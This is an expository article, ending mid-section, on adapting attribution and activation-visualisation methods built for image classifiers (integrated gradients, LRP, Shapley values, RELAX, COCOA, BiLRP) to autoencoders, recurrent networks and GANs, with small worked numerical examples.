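# Explaining autoencoders, recurrent networks and generative adversarial networks with tools built for image classifiers

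## What explanation tools for image classifiers take for granted

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but a person can't tell from a million numbers why one input led to one output. Explanation tools are methods that partly explain why. Researchers developed most of the common ones on image classifiers, which take one picture, compute once from input to output, and return a score for each class on a fixed list. Autoencoders compress data, recurrent networks process sequences, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce images, and each of them lacks something that tools built for classifiers need.

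The tools fall into two families, attribution and activation visualisation. Attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to one chosen number that the network computes. For example, it can show which pixels raised the score for "dog" and which lowered it. Activation visualisation shows what an internal unit of the network responds to, usually by finding or synthesising pictures that activate it.

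A small classifier is enough to explain both. It takes a photograph as a grid of pixel brightnesses and scores it for three classes: dog, cat and boat. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Later layers do the same to the outputs of the previous layer, and the last layer returns the three scores. Units that share weights at different positions form a channel, whose output is a small map of where a pattern occurs in the picture.

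### Attribution

Suppose the classifier has given a photograph a high score $S$ for "dog". That score is the target scalar, the single number to explain. The simplest method, gradient saliency, treats the network as approximately linear near that photograph. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. In the approximation to a deep network, the weights are the partial derivatives $\partial S/\partial x_i$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes these derivatives in a single backward pass and displays their absolute values as a map, which is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score most.

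Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value and keeps the sign, so it also shows evidence against the class. Both methods go wrong where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

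Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the whole way from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "information absent", to the actual input $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the levelled-off function, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the function. This is an instance of completeness, the property that attributions add up to the target scalar's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. (Other papers call it summation to delta, efficiency or local accuracy.) Integrated gradients has this property by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan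 and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, and they recommend checking completeness to see whether enough points were used.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), passes the output value backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Its governing principle is conservation, meaning that the shares in every layer add up to the output value. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, a common version of LRP returns exactly gradient times input, although the procedure looks quite unlike a gradient.

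Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still in view, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. The result depends on the size of the square, and in a demonstration by Ancona and colleagues only the larger squares picked out the main subject of the picture. Occlusion also takes a lot of computation. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, counts 3,136 runs of the network for one occlusion map, against 32 for integrated gradients.

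Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The idea is to reveal the pixels one after another, note how much the score changes when pixel $i$ appears, and average that change over every possible order of appearance. With $F$ for the set of all pixels and $v(T)$ for the score when only the pixels in $T$ are known,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

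In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took $v(T)$ to be the model's average output given the known features. They showed that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this formula satisfies completeness and two other conditions, one of which is that a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features and far too many possible orders to try, so in practice people approximate the attributions.

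### Three pixels by hand

Linear scores make the arithmetic visible, and they are less of a toy than they seem: *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points to a linearisation somewhere inside each of the main attribution methods. Take a picture of three pixels with values 3, 1 and 4, and the score

$$S = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$$

For this picture, $S = 6 - 3 + 2 + 1 = 6$. A black picture (all zeros) scores 1, so a complete attribution with black as its baseline has to add up to 5.

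| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 6 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Occlusion with black | 6 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, grey baseline (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Output shared by absolute size of each term | 3.27 | 1.64 | 1.09 | 6 |

The sum of the gradient row has no particular meaning. By absolute size, the gradient ranks pixel 2 first, while gradient times input ranks pixel 1 first. Neither ranking is a mistake. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, which describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and gradient times input a global one, which describes the effect of having the feature compared with a baseline.

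Three methods give identical attributions, as they must. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any method with completeness, sensitivity and linearity reduces to gradient times input on a linear model. However, changing the baseline from black to mid-grey flips the sign of pixel 2's attribution. Its brightness of 1 is brighter than black, which lowers the dog score by 3 points, but darker than grey, which raises it by 3. Shapley values also match the grey row if each pixel's average brightness over the data is 2, because Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model multiplies the weight by the difference between the pixel and its mean.

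Bach and colleagues use a rule like the one in the last row to show that conservation alone guarantees very little. The rule distributes the full output of 6, but it counts pixel 2 as support for "dog" even though that pixel's term in the score is negative.

Even reasonable methods can disagree when the inputs interact. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight path between them, so integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to it. The Shapley procedure switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. The score changes only at the second switch, so each input gets one half. Both methods give attributions that add up to the full change in the score, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring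 one over the other is somewhat subjective.

### Activation visualisation

The direct way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest for each channel, cropped to the relevant patch, next to a projection of the activation back into pixels. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background. *On Explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Parafita Martínez, 2018) describes a channel that appears at first to respond to baseballs, but some of its top pictures are of tyres, so the common element is probably stripes. If the collection had contained no tyres, the channel would still have appeared to respond to baseballs.

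Activation maximisation gets round the limits of the collection by synthesising a picture. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and kept the network's weights fixed while they adjusted the pixels, step by step along the gradient, to find an image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert^2$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the raw score because the class probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The same procedure works for any unit inside the network. It settles the stripes in Parafita Martínez's example, but for another channel the synthesised picture is still ambiguous between tall buildings and blue sky.

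Both techniques rely on a person to look at the resulting pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a dataset in which human annotators marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. It keeps the top 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations, which turns the unit's activation map into a mask, and compares that mask with the marked region for each of 1,197 concepts. The comparison uses intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this value exceeds 0.04.

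"Network Dissection" reports an experiment that bears on whether single units are worth interpreting. It applied a random rotation to mix the 256 channels of a late layer, which keeps all the information and lets an adjusted network classify exactly as before. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units, although accuracy did not require it.

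The threshold of 0.04 is low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown reach an overlap of only about 30 per cent. Its more serious objection is that a match does not establish that the unit contributes to the network's decision about that concept. In an example from Zeiler and Fergus, the strongest channel of the top layer responded to human faces in a photograph of several objects, but occlusion showed that the class score depended on a dog.

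### How the classifier became the standard case

In 2012 a convolutional network reached an error rate of 16.4 per cent on ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand classes. The runner-up had 26.1 per cent. Nobody could say why the network performed so well, and Zeiler and Fergus argued that without an explanation, people could improve it only by trial and error. After making pictures of its first two layers, they used what they saw to decide to shrink the filters and space them more closely, and the error went down.

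Activation maximisation was first used on networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues report that earlier researchers who applied it to an unsupervised autoencoder needed a separate set of annotated images to find out which neuron corresponded to which class. A classifier doesn't need this step, because its final layer has one labelled neuron per class. Explanation software relies on this arrangement. The attribution methods in Alber's review all take a function from the input to one output neuron and return a map with the shape of the input. His code selects the output neuron with the largest value.

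### Five conditions

Explanation tools for image classifiers depend on five things that the classifier supplies: a named scalar to explain, an input whose parts a person can interpret, a sensible baseline, a computation that runs once without loops, and some way to tell a right explanation from a wrong one.

An explanation of the target scalar is useful only if we know what the scalar means. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, illustrate this with a model of prostate cancer that has two outputs, the risk of death with treatment and without. A doctor can ask for an attribution of either output, or of their difference, which is the effect of the treatment, and can interpret all three because both outputs have a known meaning.

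These tools also assume that people can recognize the parts of the input. The tool only marks positions on a grid, so a heatmap over a photograph is useful because the viewer can see that the bright region is an ear. Words and laboratory values work equally well as inputs because people can read them too.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines a baseline as an uninformative input with a score near zero, such as a black image. A low score is not enough by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image with a zero score for "elephant". Attributions measured from that image would partly reflect that change. They want the baseline to convey no signal at all, and a black image comes close for photographs. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word. No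 real word has that vector, but unimportant words tend to have small ones.

Propagation methods depend most on the single pass. Bach and colleagues define LRP for classifiers that can be split into successive layers, and its basic rule divides a sum among its terms, so it does not apply where two signals are multiplied. Ancona and colleagues found that multiplication also makes DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that propagates differences from a baseline, lose completeness. Methods that use only the network's outputs or its ordinary gradient avoid this problem but need more computation.

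Explanation tools also assume that one can tell a right explanation from a wrong one, which is only partly true for image classifiers. Annotators have drawn boxes round the objects in many ImageNet pictures, so one can check whether the attribution falls inside them. Alber did this for a whole validation set. The class "basketball" scored worst, with most of the attribution outside the box, and the classifier labelled a basketball with no sports scene around it "ping-pong ball". The attribution was therefore probably accurate and the classifier at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no test they could think of distinguished between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving method and the artefacts of altering the image, so they relied on axioms instead. The axioms have not settled the question either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated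 Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work produced counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are the only method to satisfy the axioms, and offer other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy.

### Autoencoders, recurrent networks and GANs

An autoencoder's encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a short vector called the latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the photograph from that code. Training minimizes the difference between the original and the copy, so it needs no labels. The variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the codes close to a known probability distribution. As Schneider explains in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024), this makes it easy to draw a new code at random and decode it into a new picture.

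An autoencoder has no named target scalar. The encoder returns a vector whose entries have no stated meaning, and Crabbé and van der Schaar see no obvious way for a user to choose which entry to explain. The full autoencoder returns an image, which can be reduced to a single number, the reconstruction error. But a black image is then a doubtful baseline, because a network trained on photographs may not reproduce it well. The decoder on its own has a further problem, because its input is the code, whose entries nobody can interpret.

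Sparse autoencoders share an origin with the autoencoders above, but they are tools for explaining other models rather than models that need explaining. Researchers train them on another model's internal activations to rewrite those activations as a few active features out of many.

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a day of heart-rate readings, one step at a time. At each step it combines the new item with its hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous step, and produces an updated hidden state, using the same weights each time. This violates the condition of a single pass without loops. Copying the network once for every time step removes the loop and produces a very deep network. But the most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also has gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes.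 The propagation rules don't cover these products, and Alber still listed LSTMs as a challenge for most such methods in 2019.

Gradients can pass through a recurrent network's loop. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to an LSTM-based translation system and got sensible word pairings, with the German output "morgen" attributed mostly to the English input "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps along the path because the network is so nonlinear. Translation also has many target scalars, because each output word has its own probability, which needs its own attribution.

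A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator, which turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which scores images as real or generated. The discriminator is an image classifier with two classes, so attribution applies to it with little change. The generator is roughly a classifier in reverse, since it takes noise as input and outputs an image instead of a score. The individual entries of the noise vector have no meaning that a person could recognize. The generator also has no natural baseline, because a vector of zeros produces an image just as any other vector does.

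A typical GAN generator computes its output in one pass, and its inner channels are maps that line up with the image it is generating. This makes it better suited to activation visualisation than to attribution. For example, Bau and colleagues cite a video-generating network in which one unit responds to people.

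## Explaining an autoencoder's code when there is no class to explain

In many applications, people keep only the encoder of an autoencoder. They use the code to cluster pictures, search for similar ones, or provide the input to a small classifier. To find out which pixels determined a code, they need a scalar to explain, and no single entry of the code is an obvious choice.

Adding up the code's entries gives a single number, but that number depends on how training arranged the axes. If the encoder had learned an entry with the opposite sign, the decoder could have learned to flip it back, and the autoencoder would rebuild exactly the same pictures. But the sum and its attributions would be different.

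### The label-free wrapper

Crabbé and van der Schaar get a scalar by comparing two codes. With $f$ for the encoder, $x$ for the picture to explain and $x'$ for an altered version of it, their target scalar is the inner product

$$g_x(x') = \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(x')$$

The attribution method varies only $x'$. The code $f(x)$ stays fixed and its entries serve as weights, so an entry has more influence the larger it is, and none if it is zero. In software, this takes a short wrapper around the encoder. Existing attribution code can treat the wrapper as an ordinary function with one output.

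The wrapper works with any attribution method that is linear in the function it explains, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of the functions' individual attributions. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all qualify. Linearity guarantees that a single run on $g_x$ gives the same result as explaining every entry of the code separately and combining the maps with the weights $f_j(x)$, which would take 512 runs for a code with 512 entries.

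Completeness carries over too. The scores $b_i$ add up to $g_x(x)$ minus a constant, and $g_x(x)$ is the squared length of the code:

$$\sum_i b_i = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - b_0$$

For integrated gradients, $b_0$ is the value of $g_x$ at the baseline.

Take a picture of three pixels, $x = (1, 2, 0)$, and an encoder that computes the code $h = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2 - x_3)$. The code of this picture is $(3, 2)$, so the wrapper is

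$$3(x'_1 + x'_2) + 2(x'_2 - x'_3) = 3x'_1 + 5x'_2 - 2x'_3$$

Gradient times input gives the pixels scores of 3, 10 and 0. The scores add up to 13, which is $3^2 + 2^2$. Pixel 2 scores highest because it is the brightest and contributes to both entries of the code. Pixel 3 scores zero because it is black, although brightening it would change the code.

### Rotating and shifting the code

Many different codes carry the same information, and a good explanation shouldn't depend on which one the encoder learned. The table shows the scores for $x$, recalculated after three changes to the code of every picture, next to the scores for the simple sum of the entries.

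| Change to every code | Code of $x$ | Label-free scores | Scores for the sum of entries | Distances between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 3, 10, 0 | 1, 4, 0 | |
| Quarter turn | (−2, 3) | 3, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Same |
| Subtract 5 from the second entry | (3, −3) | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 0 | Same |
| Double the second entry | (3, 4) | 3, 22, 0 | 1, 6, 0 | Different |

The quarter turn replaces $(h_1, h_2)$ with $(-h_2, h_1)$. The wrapper becomes $-2(x'_3 - x'_2) + 3(x'_1 + x'_2)$, which is the same function as before. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove in general that label-free scores stay the same under any rotation, reflection or reordering of the axes, because these changes preserve inner products.

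The proof can't be extended to adding a constant to every code, and the third row shows why. After the subtraction, the wrapper is $3x'_1 + 3x'_3 + 15$, and pixel 2's score drops from the highest to zero. Yet every pair of pictures is as far apart as before, and a decoder that adds the 5 back would rebuild the same images.

So label-free scores explain a code relative to the point where all its entries are zero, but training an ordinary autoencoder does not constrain where the codes lie relative to that point. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights on the grounds that a zero means an inactive neuron when the activation function is one such as ReLU. However, the encoder of their own autoencoder for handwritten digits ends in a linear layer with no such function, so a zero there has no special meaning.

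A user can remove this dependence by subtracting the baseline's code from every code before applying the wrapper. Any added constant then cancels, and integrated gradients add up to the squared distance between the picture's code and the baseline's. The subtraction doesn't help with the last row, because a decoder could halve the doubled entry and rebuild the same pictures, but pixel 2 would still have more than twice its original score. Comparing pixels within one encoder is therefore safer than comparing scores from different encoders.

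### Masking the highest-scoring pixels

To test the scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the most important features with baseline values and measured how far the code moved, $\lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{masked}})\rVert$. If the scores are right, masking the top few features should move the code a long way. They ran this latent-shift test on three encoders:

- a denoising autoencoder with a code of only four numbers, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), with a black image as the baseline
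- an LSTM autoencoder trained on normal heartbeats from ECG5000 and tested on abnormal ones, with the average normal heartbeat as the baseline
- a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, which learns to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar codes, with a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline

On all three, the code moved sharply when they masked the first few features and more slowly after that. Every method they tried did much better than masking at random, and integrated gradients did best. The test measures how far the code moves, so it doesn't depend on the code's zero point. But it favours integrated gradients over plain gradients, because integrated gradients measure importance against the same baseline that the test substitutes. In a further test on the digits, they removed the high-scoring pixels and trained a new autoencoder on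 what was left. Its error rose more than when they removed random pixels.

Crabbé and van der Schaar then used the scores to compare encoders trained on different tasks. One autoencoder learned to copy digits, another to remove noise from them, and a third to fill in missing pixels, while a fourth network learned to classify them. The correlations of the saliency maps between these encoders ranged from .31 to .44. Crabbé and van der Schaar liken this to the agreement between two people's eye movements over the same picture. The classifier's maps were no more unusual than the others.

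They conclude that different training tasks don't produce interchangeable codes. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because the tables include no pair of encoders trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and such a pair might also agree only moderately. Part of the disagreement could also come from where each encoder's codes have their zero point, since two encoders with identical distances between codes can have quite different label-free scores.

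### Which training examples a code resembles

One can also score training examples instead of pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt two kinds of example importance. The loss-based kind estimates how much the error on a test picture would change if a given example were left out of training. An autoencoder's error also depends on its decoder, so they count only the effect that comes through the encoder's weights. The other kind uses only the codes. It either ranks training examples by how close their codes are to the test picture's code, or finds the weighted average of training codes that is closest to the test picture's code.

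The two methods based on codes need no loss function, so they also work for SimCLR, whose loss involves pairs of pictures and doesn't fit the loss-based approach. Adding a constant to every code changes neither method's result, because distances stay the same and the constant cancels in a weighted average whose weights sum to one.

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the example scores against class labels that the encoders had never seen. The highest-scoring training examples shared the test picture's class far more often than the lowest-scoring ones, and the methods based on codes usually beat the loss-based ones. Example scores from encoders trained on different tasks correlated at only .06 to .12. The classifier did stand out a little here, probably because it groups digits by a label that the autoencoders don't have. Its scores correlated with theirs at .06 to .07, compared with .10 to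 .12 among the autoencoders.

### RELAX: masking at random

RELAX asks much the same question as the label-free wrapper, but it needs no gradients. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, cover random parts of the picture and compare each resulting code with the original. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\,s\big(f(x),\, f(x \odot M)\big)\, M_i\,\big]$$

where $M$ is a random mask with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), $x \odot M$ is the masked picture, and $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two codes. A pixel scores high if the code tends to keep its direction when that pixel is visible. The angle ignores the length of the code, but it still depends on where zero lies.

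The method averages over 3,000 masks. Wickstrøm and colleagues state that this keeps the error of a pixel's score below 0.01 with a probability of 99 per cent. At that probability, however, their own bound gives an error of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and reaching 0.01 would take roughly 26,500. The method also records how much the similarity varies for each pixel, and a stricter version, U-RELAX, deletes pixels where the variation is large.

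In a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, RELAX highlighted both birds for a supervised encoder and for SwAV, an encoder trained without labels. For SimCLR, also trained without labels, it highlighted the front bird but gave the background bird little weight. Comparing the encoders' accuracies would not reveal this kind of difference.

On SimCLR codes for the PASCAL VOC photographs, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on an annotated object 68.7 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for a gradient map. Thirteen people each chose their preferred explanation for ten pictures, giving RELAX 79 of 130 votes and U-RELAX 29. These comparisons are biased in RELAX's favour because the gradient map averages the gradients of all the entries, and that average depends on the arbitrary signs of the axes, just as the sum of entries does in the table above. The tests also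 provide little evidence about faithfulness, since an encoder might well use the background, and people can prefer a map because it outlines the object they would have picked themselves. Even the faithfulness test used the predictions of a separate classifier, AlexNet, in place of the encoder.

RELAX suits applications in which the code is the final product. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) uses it on a system that finds similar liver CT scans and has no class score to explain.

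### COCOA: similar to these, unlike those

RELAX and the label-free wrapper both explain a picture's similarity to itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that this may not mean much to a person. The map looks the same whether a pixel scores high because it distinguishes a dog from cats or from meaningless noise.

Their method, COCOA, lets the user specify the comparison with two sets of examples. The corpus $C$ contains the things that the picture might resemble, and the foil $F$ the things to contrast them with. The target scalar is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

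$$\gamma(x') = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s\big(f(x'), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s\big(f(x'), f(v)\big)$$

In the three-pixel example, suppose the corpus codes average $(1, 3)$, the foil codes average $(3, 1)$, and $s$ is the inner product. The difference between the averages is $(-2, 2)$, so the target is $-2(x'_1 + x'_2) + 2(x'_2 - x'_3) = -2x'_1 - 2x'_3$, and the attributions are −2, 0 and 0. Pixel 2 had the highest label-free score, but it raises both entries equally, so it doesn't help distinguish the corpus from the foil. Pixel 1 makes the picture look more like the foil. Subtracting the foil also solves the zero-point problem when $s$ is the inner product, because adding a constant to every code only adds a constant to the target. This no longer holds exactly for the cosine, which Lin and colleagues use in their main experiments.

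They compared the targets by removing pixels in order of importance, or adding them back in that order, and tracking the probability that a classifier built on the codes gave to the corpus class. When pixels are added, a good ranking makes this probability rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. All the numbers below are for adding pixels and use RELAX-style masking as the attribution method.

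| Target | X-rays, picture from the corpus class | X-rays, picture from the other class | CIFAR-10, picture from the corpus class | CIFAR-10, picture from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself (RELAX) | 0.704 | 0.330 | 0.630 | 0.039 |
| Corpus and foil (COCOA) | 0.840 | 0.590 | 0.663 | 0.107 |
| Random order | 0.624 | 0.406 | 0.329 | 0.070 |

When the picture came from a different class, RELAX did worse than a random order. This doesn't make its map wrong, because the pixels that make a normal X-ray look like itself are the last ones to add if one wants it to look abnormal. COCOA didn't do best in every case. With integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, explaining a picture's similarity to itself did slightly better than COCOA for pictures from the corpus class, at 0.403 against 0.386.

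The corpus can be small. Lin and colleagues got good results with a single example, and using more than 20 made little difference. With CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions into the same space of codes, a caption can replace the example pictures. For a photograph of a bicycle and a car, the label-free map was scattered over the picture, while COCOA marked either the bicycle or the car, depending on the caption. But the user has to know what to ask, and COCOA can't explain similarity to a corpus the model has learned nothing about.

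### BiLRP: which parts of two pictures match

People who search a collection by code want to know why two particular pictures have similar codes. A heatmap over each picture can't fully explain this, because it doesn't show which part of one picture matches which part of the other. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which divides the inner product of two codes among pairs of pixels, one from each picture.

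BiLRP runs layer-wise relevance propagation once per code entry on each picture. For each entry, it multiplies every pixel's score in one picture's map by every pixel's score in the other's, then adds up the products over all the entries. In the three-pixel example, comparing $x$ with itself, the map for the first entry is (1, 2, 0) and the map for the second is (0, 2, 0). Pixel 2 paired with itself gets $2 \times 2 + 2 \times 2 = 8$, pixel 1 with itself gets 1, and the two mixed pairs get 2 each. The total is 13 again, and adding up the pairs for each pixel gives back the label-free scores of 3, 10 and 0. In a deep network the two methods no longer give the same scores, and BiLRP's are guaranteed to add up to the similarity only if all the network's bias terms are zero, a condition that label-free completeness doesn't need.

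Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, which it learned to do almost perfectly, so a correct explanation should connect the digits that match. The pairwise version of gradient times input mostly did this but added some spurious negative connections, which BiLRP greatly reduced.

Eberle and colleagues then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an ordinary image classifier, using the activations just before its final layers as a code. BiLRP matched eyes with eyes in two pictures of birds, but it also matched a horse's muzzle with the head of a sheep. On faces, it showed that similarity in this late layer depended on little more than the eyes or the nose, while similarity in an earlier layer depended on more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the late layer had lost information needed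 to tell people apart. They confirmed this with a simple classifier, which, on a set of 605 people, identified 62 per cent of the faces from the earlier layer and only 19 per cent from the late one.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for codes that give correct results for the wrong reasons. They built a COVID-19 detector on codes from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent, but on the more varied of its two data sources it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the scans without COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP's codes for pairs of COVID X-rays were similar because both images had text printed on them. The researchers needed no labels or record of the scans' sources to find this.

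BiLRP pointed to similar faults in general-purpose models, and Kauffmann and colleagues checked them by changing the data. The original CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, and when the researchers added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on its codes fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. SimCLR responded to the people in photographs of fish, and its accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent on fish pictures that all contained people. These drops are modest, but they are evidence independent of BiLRP, which a selection of a few striking image pairs can't provide.

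Researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes this use and compares BiLRP with integrated Jacobians. Both methods multiply together one matrix per input, but integrated Jacobians get each matrix by averaging derivatives along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients do, so they don't need a propagation rule for every type of layer.

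### Maps for the entries of a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder settles part of the problem during training, because its penalty draws the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Zero is then the centre of the normal range, and an entry far from zero is unusual. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, make a separate map for each entry $z_i$. They take the channels $A_k$ of the encoder's last convolutional layer, weight each by the average derivative of $z_i$ over its positions, add them up, and set negative values to zero:

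$$M^i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \text{average over positions of } \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial A_k}$$

The map shows which regions push the entry up. It has only the coarse resolution of the convolutional layer, and it lacks completeness. The entry's sign is also arbitrary. Training could just as well have produced $-z_i$, and the ReLU would then have removed the regions that the map now shows. Liu and colleagues suggest that an entry's map can reveal what the entry stands for, but Crabbé and van der Schaar found such maps hard to interpret even in models trained to give each entry its own meaning.

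The maps have proved more useful for finding anomalies. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on normal pictures, added up the entries of a new picture's average code, and made a map for that sum. When the model was trained on the digit 1, the map highlighted the top bar of a 7. In video of a walkway, the maps scored up to 0.92 at locating the anomalies, which were cars and bicycles (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.86 for the difference between each frame and its reconstruction. Results were mixed on photographs of manufactured goods. The maps scored 0.98 for hazelnuts but only 0.74 for capsules, where an autoencoder that compared each picture with its reconstruction scored 0.94.

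## Explaining a reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained only on normal data usually rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. Engineers use this to look for failing machines, attacks on networks and fraudulent payments. They measure the reconstruction error of each new input and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. For an input $x$ with the reconstruction $AE(x)$, the usual error is

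$$e(x) = \lVert x - AE(x)\rVert^2 = \sum_i \big(x_i - AE_i(x)\big)^2$$

The reconstruction error is a more convenient target scalar than an entry of the latent code. Its meaning is clear, because it is the number that triggers the alarm, and it needs no labels. It also doesn't depend on how training arranged the code, since the decoder compensates for any rotation, shift or stretch of the code.

The error is a sum with one term per feature, and it is still common to explain it by ranking the features by their terms. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "intrinsic explainability" for a detector of cyberattacks on electrical substations. But a feature's term only shows where the input and the reconstruction differ, and the fault may be somewhere else.

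### One bad value, three errors

Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, so normal data always have $x_1 = x_2 = x_3$. A linear autoencoder can reconstruct normal data perfectly by compressing the three readings to their mean and returning that mean three times. Suppose the first sensor then fails.

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
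| Squared error | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The total error is 6, and a third of it falls on the two healthy sensors because the bad reading changed the code and all three outputs depend on it.

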